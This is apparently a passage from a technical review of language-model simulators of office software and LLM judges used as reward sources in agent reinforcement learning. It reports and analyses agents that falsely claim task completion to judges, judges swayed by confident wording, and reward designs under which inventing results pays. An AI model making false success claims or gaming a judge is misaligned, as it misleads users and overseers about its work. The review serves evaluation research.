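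| 5 | 0–4 | 1–6 |
| 6 | 0–8 | 3–9 |
| 7 | 6–50 | 6–24 |
| 8 to 12 | 0–25 | 0–10 |

Liu, Hui and colleagues call the drop a "state-change cliff" and place a qualitative threshold at five changes. Much of the drop may occur simply because Config Match requires every change to be right. A model that gets each change right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of them right in 22% of cases with three changes and 8% with five. GPT-5.4 scored 60% with one change, 36% with three and 2% with five. Its score with five changes is below the predicted 8%, but a special threshold isn't needed to explain the overall pattern.

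The difficulty of simulating a call also depends on what it changes. All six models in a detailed comparison correctly simulated a call that blocks ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, because the ten new entries differ only in their dates. Calls that change several unrelated fields are much harder. Among the failures that involved three or more changes and required new items, the models left out new items in 68 to 79% of cases. A typical omission is the log entry that an application writes alongside the main change.

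Some errors contradict data in the prompt. One call marks a task as completed, and the stored data list it as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro that another task had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 that the task didn't exist. Many task managers have rules like these, but this one's code would have accepted the call. An office simulator that made such mistakes would teach the agent to work around rules that the real application doesn't have.

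### Correct replies with wrong data

Unlike a wrong reply, an error in the stored data may leave no trace in the trajectory. In the password system, checking a code should change five fields. All seven models got at least one of these fields wrong, but six still returned exactly the right reply.

Liu, Hui and colleagues report that, for four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), 50 to 64% of the data errors in cases with three or more changes were accompanied by a correct reply. Their detailed tables imply higher figures, from at least 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to at least 75% for GLM-5. By either count, the agent sees no sign of the error in at least half of these cases.

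Moving a meeting can easily involve this many changes. Suppose Bob has a meeting with three colleagues in a company calendar that notifies attendees automatically. A single call to move it might have to change:

- the meeting's start time
- its end time
- the time of the last modification
- the response status of each attendee, from "accepted" back to "awaiting reply"
- the outbox, which gains a message to each attendee

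That makes nine changes, but the reply may be as short as "Event updated". A simulator can easily produce that reply and still omit the message to Carol.

Such errors can silently corrupt the training signal, as Liu, Hui and colleagues warn, but they don't always do so. If the reply is correct and the agent never looks at the calendar or outbox again, the trajectory is the same as it would have been with the real software, so a judge that reads only the trajectory has the same evidence. The error matters when the agent reads the data again, or when a program calculates the reward from the simulated data.

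An agent that checks its work is therefore more exposed to these errors. If it opens the outbox and finds no message to Carol, it may send a second one or give up, even though its first call was correct. An agent that finishes without checking never sees the error and collects the reward. Over many attempts, GRPO could train the agent not to check.

OfficeBench requires fewer changes per call, because its calendar and e-mail are simple files and the agent notifies people itself. Moving the meeting would take one call to delete the old event, one to create the new one and three to send the e-mails, each making roughly one change. The best model on the original benchmark got single changes right 72% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, the data would be correct after all five calls in only 19% of attempts. The real figure is probably higher, because saving a short e-mail is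 simpler than many of the single changes in EnvSimBench. The calculation still shows why a simulator that stores its own predictions needs a very low error rate.

Simia-RL stores no data that could go wrong in this way. Each time o4-mini reconstructs the calendar, it may correct an earlier omission or introduce a new one, so Config Match measures o4-mini's reliability only indirectly.

### Whether the scoring is too strict

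Exact matching makes the replies look worse than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, mostly because it wrote "Security not found" without the surrounding data structure. An agent would understand either version. Config Match avoids this problem but gives no credit for partly correct answers. In the password example, the seven models together got 19 of 35 field values right, but each scored zero.

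A more serious objection is that some values depend on the clock. The password system stores the exact time of each check, which no model can predict from the code. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five changes and failed only because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Liu, Hui and colleagues analysed six models and found that fields that depend on the clock or similar run-time values appear in 23 to 28% of the failures with three or more changes.

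GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 test cases with three or more changes, and 28% of those failures involved such a field. If that 28% counted as successes, its Config Match would rise from 19% to about 42%. The same calculation gives 30 to 40% for the other five models. Clock values can therefore explain many of the failures, but even under this generous assumption, every model would fail more than half of the cases.

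The original groups with the most changes are also very small, with only four cases at twelve changes. The larger set confirms the decline, but its cases may not be fully independent. With three changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the correct reply in all 100 cases and the correct data in none. Such extreme results suggest that many cases repeat the same operation. If so, the margins of error are wider than the number of cases implies.

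Switching on reasoning barely helps. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% on cases with changes, but no model exceeded 25%. This matters for Simia-RL, whose simulator is a reasoning model. (o4-mini itself was not in the test.)

These tests may understate how well the simulator would imitate real applications, because EnvScaler generated the environments automatically. Their rules can be arbitrary, so a model's general knowledge of task managers or booking systems can mislead it. The same knowledge might help it simulate a widely used calendar. Testing this requires recordings of real applications.

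### Predictions from the history alone

AgentWorldBench, the test set in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uses recordings of real software. The Qwen Team ran five agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks and took 2,170 steps from the recordings. For text-based environments, the team took the first and last steps of each trajectory and three in between, then kept a random half of all the steps. The simulator receives a description of the environment and the history, which may include a description of the starting state, and predicts the next observation. This setup is much closer to how a simulator works during training.

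GPT-5.2 judges each prediction against the real observation. It gives marks from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the final score is their average, rescaled to a maximum of 100. A prediction has to match exactly only where the history determines the answer, such as the contents of a file that the agent has just written. Details that the history doesn't determine, such as a timestamp or the contents of an older file, only have to be plausible.

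Giving the judge the real observation makes its task easier, because it can compare two texts instead of predicting what the software would do. When the Qwen Team repeated the scoring with three different judges, the scores differed but the rankings of the simulators were very similar, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

The Qwen Team's 397-billion-parameter simulator scored highest overall, at 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. A half-point lead on a benchmark that the same team designed is not strong evidence that its simulator is better. The comparison with Qwen3.6-Plus is more useful. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.81, and agents barely improved when the team used it to train them. This is some evidence that the score predicts how useful a simulator is for training, but it is based on only two simulators.

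The tests of tools connected through MCP, which include queries to Notion databases, are the closest to office work. For a subset of cases, the Qwen Team also wrote programs that check specific points. One group tests whether the simulator returns an error when the real software did. Another tests whether it respects earlier changes, for example when the agent updates a record and queries it later. The MCP results, with the checks in per cent, include:

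| Simulator | Judge's score | Errors reproduced | Earlier changes respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.10 | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.90 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.31 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 68.24 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.87 | 64.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 64.79 | 68.9 | 60.0 |

The best simulator failed to produce an appropriate error in about one case in six. A simulator of office software with the same fault could confirm an edit that the real application would refuse.

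For the larger Qwen model, training on recorded software left the judge's score unchanged but raised consistency with earlier changes by ten points. Because the judge's score averages five marks, it can hide differences in consistency, the property an office simulator most needs. Consistency was much lower in other environments. In command-line terminals, where files and settings change constantly, the best simulator passed only 56.1% of the consistency checks.

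The program checks are not fully independent of the judge. The Qwen Team kept only cases where the program's verdicts agreed with scores from a judge that saw the real output, which may have removed some harder cases. The team also writes that its larger simulator ranks second on the program checks, but its table shows it fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.

Given these results, the 99% single-step accuracy in structured text games looks like a special case. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, the study that produced that figure collected 40,000 to 70,000 trajectories for each of its five environments.

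### Differences that these tests miss

A simulator could pass both benchmarks and still represent a company's software badly, because real applications also have access rights, delays and costs. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the differences between simulation and reality by the part of the decision process that they affect. They don't discuss office software specifically, but their scheme fits it well:

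| Part of the process | Example in an office | What a simplified simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A long spreadsheet arrives in several pages, with many irrelevant rows | Returns a short, clean table |
| Action | Bob can see Carol's calendar but has no right to edit it | Accepts the edit |
| Action | A change takes a minute to reach other users | Applies it at once |
| Transition | The server delivers a message to two of three recipients | Reports complete success or complete failure |
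| Reward | The task is done, but Carol has received the same e-mail four times | Gives the full reward |

Timeouts are one example of why this matters. If the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation that its e-mail was sent, the message may or may not have gone out, so a careful agent checks the outbox before trying again. An agent trained only on immediate successes and clear errors has no reason to learn this and may send the e-mail twice.

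EnvSimBench covers little of this, because its programs run without delays and always give the same result for the same input. AgentWorldBench includes real errors such as denied permissions and timeouts, but only where they occurred in the recordings or where the Qwen Team added an instruction to simulate them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend domain randomisation, a method from robotics that varies the simulator's properties at random during training so that the agent can't rely on any particular version. For tool use, this means adding timeouts, incomplete replies and confusingly similar tools, much like the perturbations in the Qwen Team's training experiments. The method can teach general habits such as checking before trying again, but rules about who may edit which calendar at a particular company have to come from that company. The paper proposes a research programme and doesn't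 test these remedies on office agents.

### Simulated people

Office agents also need simulated people, such as a user who explains a task or a colleague who declines a meeting. Simulated people are harder to test than simulated software because a person has no single correct reply. One can still check whether the simulated person follows their instructions and stays consistent with the facts of the task.

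The clearest evidence comes from τ²-bench. Its simulated customer made far fewer errors in the telecom tasks, where a program stored the phone's state, than in the older retail tasks. The same approach could work in an office. If a program keeps Carol's calendar, the model playing Carol only has to put her availability into words, and it has less opportunity to accept a meeting when she is busy.

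A simulated user can follow the facts it is given and still behave unlike a real person. Simulated users tend to write complete, grammatical requests, usually in the language of the training tasks, unless their prompts specify otherwise. Real users make typing errors, change their minds and write in their own language. In the multilingual tests that Liu, Chen and colleagues cite, Qwen3-Next-80B made errors in 5.5% of its tool calls when the requests were in English, 46.5% when they were in Chinese and 32.0% when they were in Igbo. Training with only English-speaking simulated users would not expose an agent to this problem.

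Training simulated users on real conversations can make them more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a project that trained a model on 384,000 conversations between people and chatbots, with the roles swapped so that the model learned to write the person's side. Such a model may sound more like a real user, but conversations with a chatbot differ from e-mails between colleagues. For office work, the training data would have to come from offices, where privacy is an obstacle.

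### Supplying the state at every step

The simplest remedy for inconsistent simulation is to store the application's data outside the language model and put them into the prompt at every step, so that the simulator doesn't have to reconstruct the calendar from a long history. EnvSimBench already does this, and its results show the remedy's limits. Models given the correct data and the code still made errors, mostly in working out what a call should change.

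It also makes each step require more computation. The data and code for one step in EnvSimBench take up to about 5,000 tokens. At that length, even the lower maximum for Simia-RL's office run, 25,600 simulator calls, would require about 128 million tokens of input. A real mailbox is also far larger than the benchmark's databases, so a program would have to select the relevant messages first, and a wrong selection would bring the inconsistencies back.

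When the code is available, running it gives the exact result with very little compute, so it is unclear why a language model should imitate it. Simulation makes sense where the code can't run, for example because it depends on a company's internal servers, or where only a description of the application exists. EnvSimBench doesn't test these cases, and the models would probably do worse in them.

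### A small simulator trained for the task

Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained their own simulator from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 6,230 recorded steps from environments that don't appear in the benchmark. Its overall Config Match was 45.3%. The best large-model scores were 42.3% without reasoning and 43.5% with reasoning. Its Feedback Match was 79.5%, close to GLM-5's 80.5%.

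This is a strong result for such a small model, but the simulator is still unreliable. On cases with changes, it got the data right 27% of the time. Its advantage comes entirely from calls with one to four changes. With five or more, it was right in 11 of 150 cases, compared with 18 for GPT-5.4. The training and test environments also come from the same generator, EnvScaler, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with its style of code and replies.

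The choice of training examples had a large effect. A version trained only on calls that change something scored slightly higher on the data, at 47.5%. But it never produced the correct reply when a call failed or changed nothing, because its training examples included no such cases. An office simulator trained only on recordings of successful work could have the same flaw and report success whatever the agent does.

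Training cost little because it needed only two graphics processors. Liu, Hui and colleagues also used the model in EnvScaler's own production process, where it replaced a group of large models. They report cost savings of over 90%, and 204 environments passed the quality check, compared with 191 before. The higher number doesn't necessarily mean better environments because, as they point out, the quality check and the model's training data have similar origins, which makes the evaluation partly circular. The reported savings also exclude the cost of the executable environments that provided the training data.

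### Environments written as code

A language model can also write an application's code once, before training starts, so that an ordinary program runs the simulation. EnvScaler and AWM (Agent World Model) take this approach. For a calendar, the model would write the database and the functions that create, move and delete events, and a program would run these functions whenever the agent calls them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes how such systems use errors from running the code to correct it, and names reproducibility and the enforcement of rules as the main advantages.

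Executable environments can still contain faults. EnvScaler keeps an environment if its pass rate on the quality check is at least 0.85, so a small share of the environment's behaviour may be wrong. Such a fault is the same in every attempt, and an agent can learn to exploit it or adapt to it. But a person can find the fault in the code, fix it once and test the fix. There is no comparable way to fix a fault permanently in a language model that writes each response anew.

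A code-built environment needs most of its work at the start, for writing and testing, and each later step takes little computation. A simulated environment needs little preparation but a model call for nearly every step. Code is therefore the better choice when many agents will train on the same few applications, and simulation when a developer wants a brief trial of many different ones. Training in a code-built environment can still be slow, as EnvScaler's run took far longer than TRUSTEE's on the same number of processors.

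Code is particularly well suited to simulating calendars, files and mailboxes, where the rules are clear and each change has to persist. It is less suited to writing a colleague's reply or a realistic project report. A mixed environment can use a program for the stored data and a language model for these texts, as τ²-bench does with its simulated telephone. Neither will reproduce a company's hidden rules unless someone supplies them.

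## Tests of the judge against recorded outcomes

Even with a perfect simulator, the reward would still depend on a judge that reads text. Researchers can test such a judge on recorded trajectories whose outcomes a program or a person has established. The results vary widely. In the largest study, most judges could not tell real successes on customer-service tasks from failed attempts in which the agent claimed to have finished. In a 2026 test on phone tasks, the best judge, which had access to screenshots, was right about nine times in ten.

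### False successes in two benchmarks

For *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 trajectories from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, spanning eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's programs had classified 8,146 of them as successes and 1,730 as failures.

Advani identified false successes by searching the agent's last message in each failed attempt for two sets of text patterns. The first set covers completion phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and the second covers admissions such as "unable to process" and offers to transfer the customer to a human. A failed attempt counts as a false success if the message matches only the first set, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither. Advani classified 616 attempts as false successes, 753 as honest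 failures and 361 as ambiguous.

False successes made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the phone. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. These agents were not training against a language model judge on these tasks, so a developer should expect false claims from the first training step. GRPO can reinforce these claims if the judge accepts them.

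AppWorld, the other benchmark, is closer to office work. Its tasks involve e-mail, calendars, payments, music and shopping, and programs check the stored data afterwards. Many of its agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not need text patterns to identify their claims. Two of the four agent designs always reported success when they finished, and Advani excluded them. The other two produced 1,879 failed trajectories that included a report, and the agent reported success in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

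These two designs reported success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. A judge that accepted every report would have rewarded more failures than successes. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, but a small office agent early in training may be no more reliable.

### Five judges and six prompts

Advani tested five models as judges on 295 of the τ²-bench trajectories, with roughly 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures (these are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than 295). The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the predecessor of the model that judges in Simia-RL. Each gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence $c$ in that verdict between 0 and 1. Advani converted these into a failure score $s$, equal to $1-c$ if the verdict was "completed" and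 $c$ otherwise.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. The results were:

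| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Without last message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| With checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Without agent's text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
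| With task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

The highest AUROC is 0.640, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's last message. For a judge that gives verdicts without confidence scores, AUROC equals $1-(a+b)/2$, where $a$ is its false-positive rate and $b$ its false-negative rate. An AUROC of 0.64 then corresponds to $1-a-b = 0.28$. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the agent's behaviour, they multiply the reward for real success by this factor. For o3-mini, which scores 0.478 on the full trajectory, the factor is slightly negative, at $-0.044$.

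With groups of about 100, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly exceeds chance under four of the six prompts. The other four judges' results are all compatible with guessing.

Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. Both are failures, so a good judge should fail both. AUROC for this comparison was only 0.18 to 0.30 under the five ordinary prompts, so the honest failure got the higher failure score in 70 to 82% of pairs. This seems to show that judges recognise a failure more easily when the agent admits it, rather than that they are "systematically anti-correlated with truth", as Advani argues. It would still harm training, because an agent that announces a refund it never made would be more likely to earn the reward than one that admits the failure.

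### Weaknesses of the false-success study

The text patterns are crude enough to treat any "has been" as a completion phrase, so an honest failure that includes "your request has been declined" could count as a false success. Such mistakes are fairly rare, since a human check of 200 trajectories agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases. GPT-5, given the same definitions, agreed with the human labels in only 83.5%.

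A confident message can also be partly true. If an agent correctly refunds one order but doesn't cancel another as requested, "your refund has been processed" is accurate, but the attempt counts as a false success because the final database is wrong. A judge should still fail it, but the missed cancellation is harder to find than a refund that never happened.

The judges' accuracy may also depend on how much of each trajectory they could read. Advani cut tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300 when preparing trajectories for some small text classifiers. If the judges read the same shortened text, some may have missed the evidence they needed.

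Under the last prompt, three judges received the task's full specification, including the list of expected actions, in addition to the full trajectory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632, up from 0.576 on the full trajectory alone, so the specification may have helped a little, though a judge with a list of expected actions should do much better. Advani concludes that the judges "do not lack information" by comparing 0.632 with 0.640, which is Claude Sonnet 4.5's score without the last message.

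The judges were also older, and mostly weaker, than the agents they judged. In Simia-RL the judge is stronger than the agent, with o4-mini judging a model of 7 billion parameters. A small agent's mistakes may be more obvious, so these results could overstate the problem at the start of such a run. As the agent improves, the run would become more like the test.

The AppWorld test of judges is much less informative. Three judges evaluated 200 trajectories, and their best AUROC was 0.537. All 200 trajectories were failures. In half of them the agent falsely reported success, and in the other half it correctly reported failure. A perfect judge would fail them all with equal confidence and score 0.5, so the result cannot show whether these judges distinguish success from failure in AppWorld. The judges also received only the sequence of calls, without the apps' responses, and one prompt left out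 the task.

Advani recommends small text classifiers as a first filter for human reviewers. On τ²-bench tasks absent from its training data, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83. With 10% of trajectories flagged, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair because the two test sets contained different shares of false successes. Each share can be calculated from the published figures as the flag rate times precision divided by recall, which gives $0.10 \times 0.50 / 0.72 \approx 7\%$ for the classifier and $0.10 \times 0.58 / 0.13 \approx 45\%$ for the judge. If 45% of the trajectories are false successes, flagging 10% cannot catch more than about 22% of them.

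AUROC does not depend on this mix, so the classifier's lead of 0.83 to 0.64 is better evidence. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, and its score fell to about 0.67 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. It would also be a risky source of reward because it relies on patterns in the text that an agent could learn to avoid.

### Judges with screenshots

A test of newer judges had better results. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 combinations of judging method and model with human labels on phone tasks. The best combination, a simple method with a Gemini model, agreed with the human labels in 90.9% of cases. Its estimates of 24 agents' success rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the human estimates.

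These results are not directly comparable with those on τ²-bench, because the phone tests include all kinds of failure, not only those in which an agent claims success. Screenshots also show what the app displays after each action, whereas a judge in a simulated office can only read what the simulator wrote. If an agent says it has created an event but the calendar on the screen is empty, a judge with the screenshot can see the contradiction.

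*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* also reports reinforcement learning with rewards from different judges, with three runs for each judge. This is close to the experiment missing for OfficeBench, since the apps were real and only the judge changed. Rule-based checks produced the best agents, followed by GPT-5-mini, then GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model. The order matched the judges' accuracy on a sample of the tasks. GPT-5.2 was a worse judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini, so a developer cannot assume that a stronger general model will give better rewards.

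GPT-5.2 and the Qwen model had the same accuracy, but the one with higher precision produced the better agent, at least in a comparison of the best version from each run. Precision is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, so this result fits the calculation that wrongly passed failures do more damage on tasks where an agent usually fails. However, the comparison covers only one pair of judges.

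### TRUSTEE's judge on single tool calls

TRUSTEE's own judge, Qwen3-8B, did well when Tang and colleagues tested it on 410 short trajectories based on a dataset in which each task has one correct tool call. Some trajectories contained the correct call and others a deliberately altered version. Qwen3-8B generated the rest, and a program labelled them by comparing their calls with the correct ones. The judge had an accuracy of 0.87, a precision of 0.72 and a recall (the share of correct trajectories it passed) of 0.93.

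Tang and colleagues conclude that the judge is "generally reliable". They do not give its false-positive rate, but it follows from the three figures. Let $\pi$ be the share of correct trajectories. The judge passes $0.93\pi$ of all trajectories rightly, and with a precision of 0.72 it passes another $0.93\pi\,(1/0.72 - 1) \approx 0.36\pi$ wrongly. It also fails $0.07\pi$ that are correct. Together these errors must make up the remaining 13%:

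$$0.36\pi + 0.07\pi = 0.13 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \approx 0.30, \qquad a \approx \frac{0.36 \times 0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.16$$

About 123 trajectories were correct and 287 were wrong. The judge passed about 115 of the correct ones and 45 of the wrong ones.

A false-positive rate of 0.16 sounds moderate, but its effect depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent completes 10% of its attempts, the judge passes $0.10 \times 0.93 = 9.3\%$ of all attempts rightly and $0.90 \times 0.156 = 14.0\%$ wrongly. About 60% of the rewarded trajectories are then failures:

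| True success rate | Share of rewarded trajectories that are failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 76% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 70% | 7% |

The agent can still learn in the top rows, because a real success is six times as likely to earn the reward as a failure. That holds only while the judge's errors are unrelated to anything the agent can control. TRUSTEE's adaptive difficulty should also keep very low success rates from lasting long.

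TRUSTEE's judge can give a trajectory +1, 0 for a near miss, or −1. Wrong trajectories averaged −0.08 in the test. If 16% of them got +1, about 24% got −1 and about 60% got 0. The judge therefore gave most wrong trajectories the score for a near miss, although a nearly correct call may do nothing useful in a real application.

The test also includes very few mistakes that the agent made itself. According to Tang and colleagues, only 20 of the trajectories that Qwen3-8B generated counted as wrong, so roughly 267 of the 287 wrong trajectories must be altered versions of correct calls. An alteration such as a wrong tool name or a missing argument is probably easier to spot than a plausible mistake by the agent. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a similar design for longer trajectories. Its labels are correct by construction, but the researchers still choose the faults.

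No trajectory in TRUSTEE's test required the judge to track a calendar change through ten later steps. The judge's low error rate on single calls therefore doesn't contradict the poor results on τ²-bench, where conversations are long and the false successes are attempts that sound convincing.

### When the program is wrong

Tang and colleagues checked by hand the 20 Qwen3-8B responses that the program had marked as failures and found that 10 were correct. In seven of these, the program's exact comparison was too strict, for example because it allowed only one form of an answer. In the other three, the reference call was malformed. The language model judge agreed with the corrected labels in 17 of the 20 cases.

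This weakens the assumption that a program's check is always correct. A strict check can also hinder training, because it gives no reward for correct work in an unexpected form. OfficeBench's looser checks accept some incorrect work.

The audit improves the judge's results only slightly. If the judge had passed all ten of the wrongly labelled trajectories, its false positives would fall from about 45 to 35 and its false-positive rate to about 0.13. At a true success rate of 10%, about 55% of rewarded trajectories would still be failures.

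The audit also provides little evidence about real mistakes, because only ten of the 20 trajectories from Qwen3-8B were wrong. The judge made three errors on the 20, so it passed between zero and three of the ten wrong trajectories.

### Agreement on gold trajectories

A judge can also be lenient despite a high rate of agreement with people. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent of the same name, with 4 billion parameters, to search for tools and call several at once, mostly in a simulator run by a fine-tuned language model. The judge during training was Qwen3-235B, which gives three verdicts: whether the answer contains everything the user asked for (quality), whether the tool results support its claims (faithfulness), and whether those results were sufficient for the task (utility).

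Yue and colleagues had people label 100 "gold" trajectories, and the judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of the verdicts for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. They conclude that the judge provides a reliable reward, but they don't say how many of the 100 trajectories had failed or how many of those failures the judge passed. Gold trajectories usually serve as examples of good work, so there may have been few failures.

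Suppose 90 of the cases were good and 10 were bad. A judge that passed all the bad ones and wrongly failed one good one would agree with people in 89% of cases, yet its false-positive rate would be 100%. A judge that caught all the bad ones but wrongly failed 11 good ones would also agree in 89% of cases, with a false-positive rate of zero. The published figure is consistent with either judge. The difference matters more in reinforcement learning, because the agent fails often during training and the judge has to separate those failures from the successes.

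The design is otherwise strict. Only a full "yes" counts in each category, so partial completion gets no credit as such. The maximum answer reward is 1.5, for "yes" in all three categories, and any "no" reduces it to 0.5 or less. The judge is also instructed not to count an honest report of failure as a completed task.

The scale creates a different problem when the tools don't return what the agent needs, which happens fairly often because the simulator is designed to introduce errors such as rate limits and network failures. If the agent honestly reports the failure, it gets −0.5. If it makes up an answer, it also gets −0.5 when the judge detects the invention, but it can get 0.5 when the judge misses it, although the judge checks this combination of verdicts a second time. Under the answer reward, inventing results therefore never scores lower than admitting failure and sometimes scores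 higher. A judge would have to catch every invention to remove this advantage, and 83% agreement on faithfulness suggests that this one does not. Giving honest reports a slightly higher reward than detected inventions would reduce the incentive to invent results.

The final tests weakly suggest that success judged by a language model can differ from success checked by a program. A simpler version of the training, which added all the rewards together before comparing attempts, raised ToolBench success from 31.9% to 47.0%, as judged by GPT-4.1. On API-Bank, where a program checks the calls, success fell from 20% to 14%. The drop is only three tasks out of 50, and the full method reached 24%, so chance may explain it.

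### Counting partial completion as success

A developer can also make the judge lenient on purpose. In *CIPO*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose between single tools and ready-made sequences of tools. They measured success with a language model judge, Qwen3.5-plus, which rated each attempt from 0 to 10. A rating of 7 or more meant "yes", 4 to 6 meant "partial", and both counted towards the main success rate.

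In the scoring guide, an attempt rated 3 or 4 calls only a few relevant tools and "misses core steps", yet a 4 counts as a success. Under the instructions, the judge should also "be tolerant of small models" and ignore tool errors if the choice of tool was reasonable. These rules make sense for comparing strategies when a simulator returns faulty results, but they are far too generous for deciding whether work is finished, because a reasonable strategy doesn't help a user whose e-mail was never sent.

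Li, Wan and colleagues provide the means to check this. On Toolathlon (the Tool Decathlon benchmark from the Qwen Team's experiments), the judge's success rates for their two agents average 35.7%. The benchmark's own programs, which inspect the final state, give 25.2% for the same 100 tasks. If the two sets of runs are comparable, at least 10.5 points of the judged successes were failures. That is 29% of all judged successes, and it implies a false-positive rate of at least 14%, because the judge may have missed some real successes as well. (The 25.2% is an average over three training runs, so the comparison is approximate.)

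The leniency did not change the ranking of the training methods. CIPO leads the next-best version by 7.2 points with partial credit, by 6.3 when GPT-4o judges and only "yes" counts, and by 7.5 with the Toolathlon programs. A lenient judge can therefore be good enough to compare finished agents that have not learned to exploit it. It is less suitable for providing the reward during training, because an agent that gets full credit for completing the main stages earns no more by completing the last one.

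Li, Wan and colleagues also ran the judge five times on each attempt and reported small differences between runs. Averaging the runs reduces random variation but not leniency, because all five follow the same generous instructions.

### Trust in the agent's claims

Leniency can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The most obvious is that the judge relies on the agent's own account of what happened. In Advani's comparison, all three judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to trajectories with confident closing language than to those with admissions of failure. Advani describes this difference as independent of the actual outcome.

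This gap alone doesn't prove that the wording misled the judges. If the comparison covers the whole test set, about half of the confident group are true successes, while almost all of the admissions come from failures, so even a perfect judge would show a gap of about 0.5. A comparison of only the failures would be more convincing.

A smaller experiment provides better evidence, because it changed only the wording of the agent's last message. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite that message as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Among the 45 with explicit signs of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict in 11 cases, or 24%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 39%. By the earlier calculation, at a rate of 24%, an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would earn more reward from empty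 claims than from honest work, but one that succeeds in 30% would not.

The agent's wording can't fully explain the low scores on τ²-bench, however. Removing the last message raised AUROC by only 0.03 on average over the five judges, and removing all of the agent's text raised it by less than 0.02. Even with the agent's claims removed, most of the judges couldn't identify the failures, apparently because they had trouble determining from the calls and results whether the task was done.

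*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) contains a larger experiment with newer judges, and it found no such trust. The task was to decide whether a code change, or patch, fixes a reported software problem. The researchers combined 21 agent configurations with 100 problems and showed each judge the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, or the patch with a message by the same agent about a different problem. For patches that had failed their tests, adding the agent's own message changed the acceptance rate as follows:

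| Judge | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 |

With about 820 failed patches for each judge, the experiment could have detected an effect near 24 points. Newer models may be less easily misled. Another possible explanation is that a patch is the work itself, so a judge can read it and ignore the message. A judge in a simulated office has nothing comparable to inspect, so it is unclear whether the result applies to office agents. It would be easy to repeat the experiment with the same three versions of office trajectories.

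### Sycophancy and related models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what a person seems to want to hear. A sycophantic judge would respond to the expectations of whoever wrote the prompt, which is different from trusting the agent's claims. Advani cites research on sycophancy by Perez and colleagues (2023), but that research concerns how models answer questions in conversation, and its results may not apply to a judge that reads a list of tool calls.

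A test for this kind of sycophancy would keep the trajectory the same and change only what the prompt suggests about the desired verdict. Advani came close by comparing neutral, terse and sceptical versions of the question. The sceptical version includes a warning that agents sometimes claim completion without doing the work, much like the one in Simia-RL's prompt. No version raised any judge's AUROC above 0.65. But AUROC would not reveal the sycophancy, because it depends only on how the judge ranks attempts. If a sceptical prompt lowers every completion score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same even though the judge passes fewer attempts. The share of failed attempts that the judge passes under each version would be more informative.

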